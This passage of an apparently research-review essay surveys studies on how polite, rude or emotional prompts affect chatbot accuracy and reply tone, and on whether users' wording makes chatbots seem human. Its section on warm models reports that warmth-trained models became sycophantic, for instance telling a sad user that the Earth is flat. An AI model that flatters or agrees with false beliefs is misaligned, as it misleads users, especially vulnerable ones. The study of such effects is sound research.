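The four-point advantage for insults in the first test amounts to two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar reported very small p-values for it, but they calculated these across ten runs of the same questions. The p-values therefore show that GPT-4o answered those 50 questions consistently, but not that insults would have the same effect on other questions. In the second test, the advantage became a disadvantage of 0.3 points, or fewer than two questions out of 570. That test used new questions and insults, and the model had to show its reasoning instead of answering with a single letter. Still, if rudeness generally helped GPT-4o, some of the benefit should have remained. The two Gemini models scored more than two points lower after the insult than after the neutral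 opening.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reused the openings from the 50-question test on 1,446 questions in six subjects, with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but the largest gap was 3.2 points and most were under 2. Only four of all 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. In one of the four, GPT-4o mini answered philosophy questions less accurately after a very polite opening than after none. The consistent direction of the gaps suggests that if insults have any effect, they slightly reduce accuracy.

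A near-zero average can hide large effects on single questions. For *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 doctoral-level science questions, a hundred times each, beginning either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and another 63 points more often with the other. Across all the questions these differences largely cancelled out, and only one of six overall comparisons was significant, in favour of "please". The gaps on single questions are too large to be chance, but they don't show that politeness caused them. Any small change of wording might shift answers as much, and the researchers did not test an equally small change unrelated to politeness.

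Emotional openings have equally small average effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests. One sad sentence was "I feel like crying over this mess." Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 94.97% right without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. Stronger wording made little further difference, and sentences written by human volunteers worked no differently from those written by GPT-4o. Rewording the mathematics problem itself did more harm, lowering accuracy for every model and every emotion, by about 7 points in the worst cases.

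Results varied most on a test of social reasoning, which asks about other people's motives and feelings. There, the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, then tested it on questions it had not seen. This is fairer than picking the best of eleven sentences after seeing the results, and the program did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five tests where they tried it. They conclude that emotional wording carries a weak signal that depends on the question. But they didn't compare the program with one that chose among six unemotional sentences, which might have done as well, so it isn't clear that the signal has anything to do with emotion.

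Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent effects in *No Universal Courtesy*, which scored the quality of replies and not just correct answers. They collected 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. Politeness improved average quality by up to 11%, though the best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. The eight quality measures include toxicity as well as clarity and depth, so tone can affect a reply's score. Some of the 11% may therefore reflect a change in tone rather than better performance.

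All of these tests used models released in 2025 or earlier, many of them small. Dobariya and Kumar suspected that tone would not affect how more advanced models answer a question. With the models tested so far, users who want a correct answer have little reason to flatter or insult a chatbot.

### Does the tone of the reply change?

A cue in a prompt can change a reply's tone without changing its accuracy. Mehta and colleagues describe work by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts. Similarly, in experiments by Kwok and colleagues, GPT-4.1 responded with sympathy to a remark about a loft budget after the user had confided something painful.

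Reply length is a less reliable sign of tone than it seems. Mehta and colleagues also cite a study by Elsweiler and others of 18,000 simulated conversations about cooking, in which impolite users received wordy replies. In Kumar and Dobariya's larger test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote about 1,222 tokens (pieces of words) per answer after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one. But the neutral opening asked for a single letter, the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully, and the rude one told it not to "give any extra text". These instructions may therefore explain the differences in length.

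A model that answers rudeness curtly matches the user's tone, but one that comforts a sad user responds to the emotion without matching it. Comfort matters more for social attribution because it brings out sentences like "I know how that feels". To test this, researchers would need to send the same request with and without an expression of sadness and count the output cues in the replies. The accuracy tests can't replace this experiment, and Zhao and colleagues say that emotional wording may affect perceived empathy differently from correctness.

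### Asking a chatbot who was wrong

A user can treat a chatbot as a person without using any emotional or polite words. Ayad and Mitra argue that anyone who asks a chatbot "Was I wrong?" after a quarrel assumes that it can make moral judgements. Such judgements require values, which people acquire by living among other people, so the user is attributing something human to the chatbot. Ayad and Mitra call this implicit humanization and say it can happen even if the user would deny thinking of the chatbot as human.

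The argument is ingenious, but people can ask "Was I wrong?" for other reasons. A user may want a summary of what most people would think, or a second look at the story, as someone might toss a coin to find out which result she hopes for. Ayad and Mitra acknowledge that people may approach chatbots more opportunistically than they do each other, which would change what the questions people ask them presuppose.

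They tested how models respond using the invented quarrels from their audit of human-like wording. GPT 4.1 Mini had based these on real posts that divided readers of a Reddit forum, and they covered 23 kinds of dilemma and ten kinds of relationship. None of the four models refused or told the user that a program can't make such a judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time. The other three more often offered insights and suggestions without saying who was wrong.

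Ayad and Mitra read this as reinforcing the user's assumption. It may be, but any useful program also answers questions, and a refusal would not necessarily seem less human, since DeVrio and colleagues' list of human-like expressions includes remarks about a program's own limits. The study also lacks a comparison. Sending the same quarrels with a request to list the arguments on each side could have shown whether asking for a verdict made the replies warmer. The replies show what models write about quarrels, but no users read them, so the effect on attribution is unknown.

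### Warm models and sad users

Training affects how a model responds to a user's emotion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models' replies seemed warmer.

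The researchers compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, and the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The article's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (preprint, 2025) also tested the questions with an added sentence about the user, such as her mood or how important the answer was. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when she expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. For sadness, the preprint reports that the gap nearly doubled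 from a baseline of 6.8 points, while the published version reports a 60% increase from 7.43 points.

Warm models were also more likely to agree with users who were wrong. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says she thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model says it is sorry and tells her she's right. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion.

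Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one drop in the smallest model's scores. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length left a gap of 6.99 points. Training three of the models on cold, concise replies did not cause a similar loss. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, produced similar errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that models learn the two habits together.

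These results qualify the finding that emotional sentences hardly affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested models as their developers released them, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The warmth experiments show that the same sort of sentence can matter more in a model trained to comfort people, which is the purpose of companion apps. But the 11.9-point gap is between two models that both received the sad message, so it doesn't show how much sadness changed the accuracy of either one.

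The experiments also did not measure social attribution. A reply that comforts the user and agrees with her contains more of the cues that make a chatbot seem human, so errors and attribution might rise together in users who are having a bad day.

### Why people are polite to chatbots

Most people say they are polite to AI, but polite wording is uncommon in recorded conversations. TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT* reports a December 2024 survey by its owner, Future, in which 71% of British and 67% of American respondents said they were polite. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. The polite category covers users who wrote "please" or "thank you", hedged their requests or expressed appreciation.

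The two results conflict less than they appear to, because one counts people and the other counts conversations. Someone who thanks a chatbot once a week can truthfully call herself polite even if most of her conversations are blunt. People who use a chatbot heavily for work may also contribute many short commands, and some respondents probably gave the answer that sounded nicer. A survey answer about manners is therefore a poor guide to how often a model receives a polite prompt.

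People give reasons for being polite to chatbots that don't depend on believing chatbots have feelings. Nathan Bos, who studies relations between people and AI at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American (*Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*) that he often writes "please" because it marks what follows as a request. He attributed his "thank you" to a well-mannered upbringing in Michigan. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* also gives habit as its first explanation, but adds that many people unconsciously treat chatbots as more than machines. One executive quoted in the article goes further, saying that our social instincts "don't distinguish between flesh-and-blood and code". If that were entirely true, people would be as polite to chatbots as they are to each other.

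*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,684 participants. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, people's politeness declined faster over a session with an AI than with another person, and a human-like avatar slowed the decline. The avatar result suggests that a more human appearance leads people to write more politely. This reverses the stronger version of the attribution claim, in which writing politely makes a chatbot seem more human. If so, users' politeness partly reflects how human the chatbot already seems to them.

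Mehta and colleagues describe a smaller experiment by Hu and others in which 25 university students used ChatGPT by voice or by text. Voice conversations produced both more politeness and higher ratings of consciousness. The voice could have caused both, so a correlation between politeness and the ratings wouldn't show that saying "please" made ChatGPT seem conscious.

To test whether polite writing raises attribution, a study would have to randomly assign people to write politely or not, then measure what each group attributed to the chatbot. Neither Lazebnik's team nor Hu's did this. The evidence therefore supports habit, usefulness and perceived human-likeness as reasons for politeness, but leaves open whether writing politely affects what people attribute to the chatbot.

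The three-factor theory gives some reason to expect that polite or emotional wording in a prompt affects how human the chatbot seems to the person who wrote it. A person who types "Thanks, sorry to bother you again" is using phrases she learned for dealing with people, which might bring her knowledge about people to mind just before she reads the reply. The phrase might also have no effect if she types it out of habit, without thinking. Describing an awful day takes more thought than typing "please" and seems more likely to have an effect, because she has to imagine somebody who could understand it.

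### From the user's state to an attribution

The main causal route from a user's mood or wish for company to her attribution runs through what she types and what comes back:

user's state → prompt wording → reply → attribution

A woman who wants sympathy after a bad day mentions it in her message. The model writes "I know how that feels", and she feels understood.

A user's wording and state may also affect attribution directly, not only through the chatbot's reply. Confiding in the chatbot may make it seem more like a confidant. As the theory's motives imply, a user who wants company may attribute more human qualities to the chatbot than another user would after the same reply. A link between warm replies and attribution therefore doesn't by itself measure the effect of warm replies.

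There is good experimental evidence that a chatbot's replies affect social attribution, since people rated chatbots given warmer instructions as more human-like. There is some evidence that prompt wording affects the replies. There is much less evidence that prompt wording affects attribution directly, rather than through the replies, and isolating that effect takes an unusual experiment.

### A test with four arms

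In ordinary use, whatever the user writes is also what the model receives. An experiment can separate the two by putting software between them. The software can remove a cue from the user's message before it reaches the model, or add one that she didn't write. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to write the cue or not, and separately to have the model receive it or not, which gives four arms. Afterwards everyone would rate how far the chatbot has feelings, on a scale from 1 to 7. These averages are invented:

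| | Model doesn't receive the cue | Model receives the cue |
|---|---|---|
| User doesn't write the cue | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| User writes the cue | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The cue raises the rating by 0.9 in total, from 2.0 when the user doesn't write it and the model doesn't receive it to 2.9 when both happen. When the user writes the cue but the model never receives it, the rating is 2.3, so 0.3 of the effect comes through writing. When the model receives a cue that the user didn't write, the rating is 2.6, so 0.6 comes through the reply. The two parts add up to 0.9. Writing the cue adds 0.3 whether or not the model receives it (2.3 − 2.0 and 2.9 − 2.6), and the model receiving it adds 0.6 whether or not the user wrote it (2.6 − 2.0 and 2.9 − 2.3).

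In real results, the two effects might not add up to the total. If the arm with both had averaged 3.3, the total effect would be 1.3, and neither part alone would account for 0.4 of it. This could happen if confiding in a chatbot made a sympathetic reply more moving. Researchers should then report the 0.4 as an interaction, as in the comparison of users and outputs, rather than divide it between the two parts.

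The choice of cue matters because some edits change the reply in ways the user would notice. If she describes an awful day and the software deletes the description, the model will reply as if she had never mentioned it. She may feel ignored, and the arm would then measure the effect of being ignored along with the effect of writing. If the software adds an awful day she never had, a sympathetic reply will baffle her. A "please" or a polite opening causes fewer problems because a reply doesn't have to acknowledge it, though a "You're welcome!" to somebody who hasn't said thank you would reveal the edit. Emotional cues could work better if everyone told the same story and only the expression of feeling varied, for instance "My manager criticised me in front of the team" with or without "and I feel awful".

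A participant who types "please" because a researcher told her to may also think about the chatbot differently from someone who chose the word herself. Researchers could reduce the difference by giving her a reason to be polite, such as a scenario about asking a favour, but they can't assign spontaneous politeness. They should stop after one exchange or apply the same treatment to every message, because the first reply will influence what she writes next.

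The effect of writing would be harder to detect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a study with four equal arms needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6 effect and nearly 800 for the same chance of detecting the 0.3 effect. Measuring beforehand how much participants want company would also show whether either effect is larger among those who want it, but this would require an even larger sample.

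### What chat logs leave mixed together

Companies' logs of real conversations, however large, contain only two of the four arms, the one with neither and the one with both, because the model receives exactly what the user wrote. With the invented averages, comparing users in these logs who received warm replies with users who received plain ones could give the 0.9 but not the 0.3 or the 0.6.

The log would probably not even show the 0.9 correctly, because users choose their own wording. Suppose that people who write emotional messages also have a stronger wish for company, which alone raises their ratings by 0.4. The log would then show a difference of 1.3 between the two groups, and an analyst who credited all of it to the warm replies would more than double their true contribution of 0.6. The user's motive helps to produce the output cue, so people with the strongest motives also read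 the warmest text. AnthroBench's results suggest how this could happen, since the models it tested behaved most like humans in conversations about friendship.

Statistical adjustment helps only if the logs record the relevant variables. An analyst could compare users who sent similar messages but received different replies, but two messages about a bad day are seldom alike, and the differences may reflect how much each writer wanted sympathy. Logs also rarely include a measure of attribution, so the analyst would have to survey the users as well. A company could instead randomly vary the warmth of its replies to the messages people actually send. This would measure the effect of the reply on real users, including lonely ones, but not the effect of writing the messages, because the company would not have varied what users wrote.
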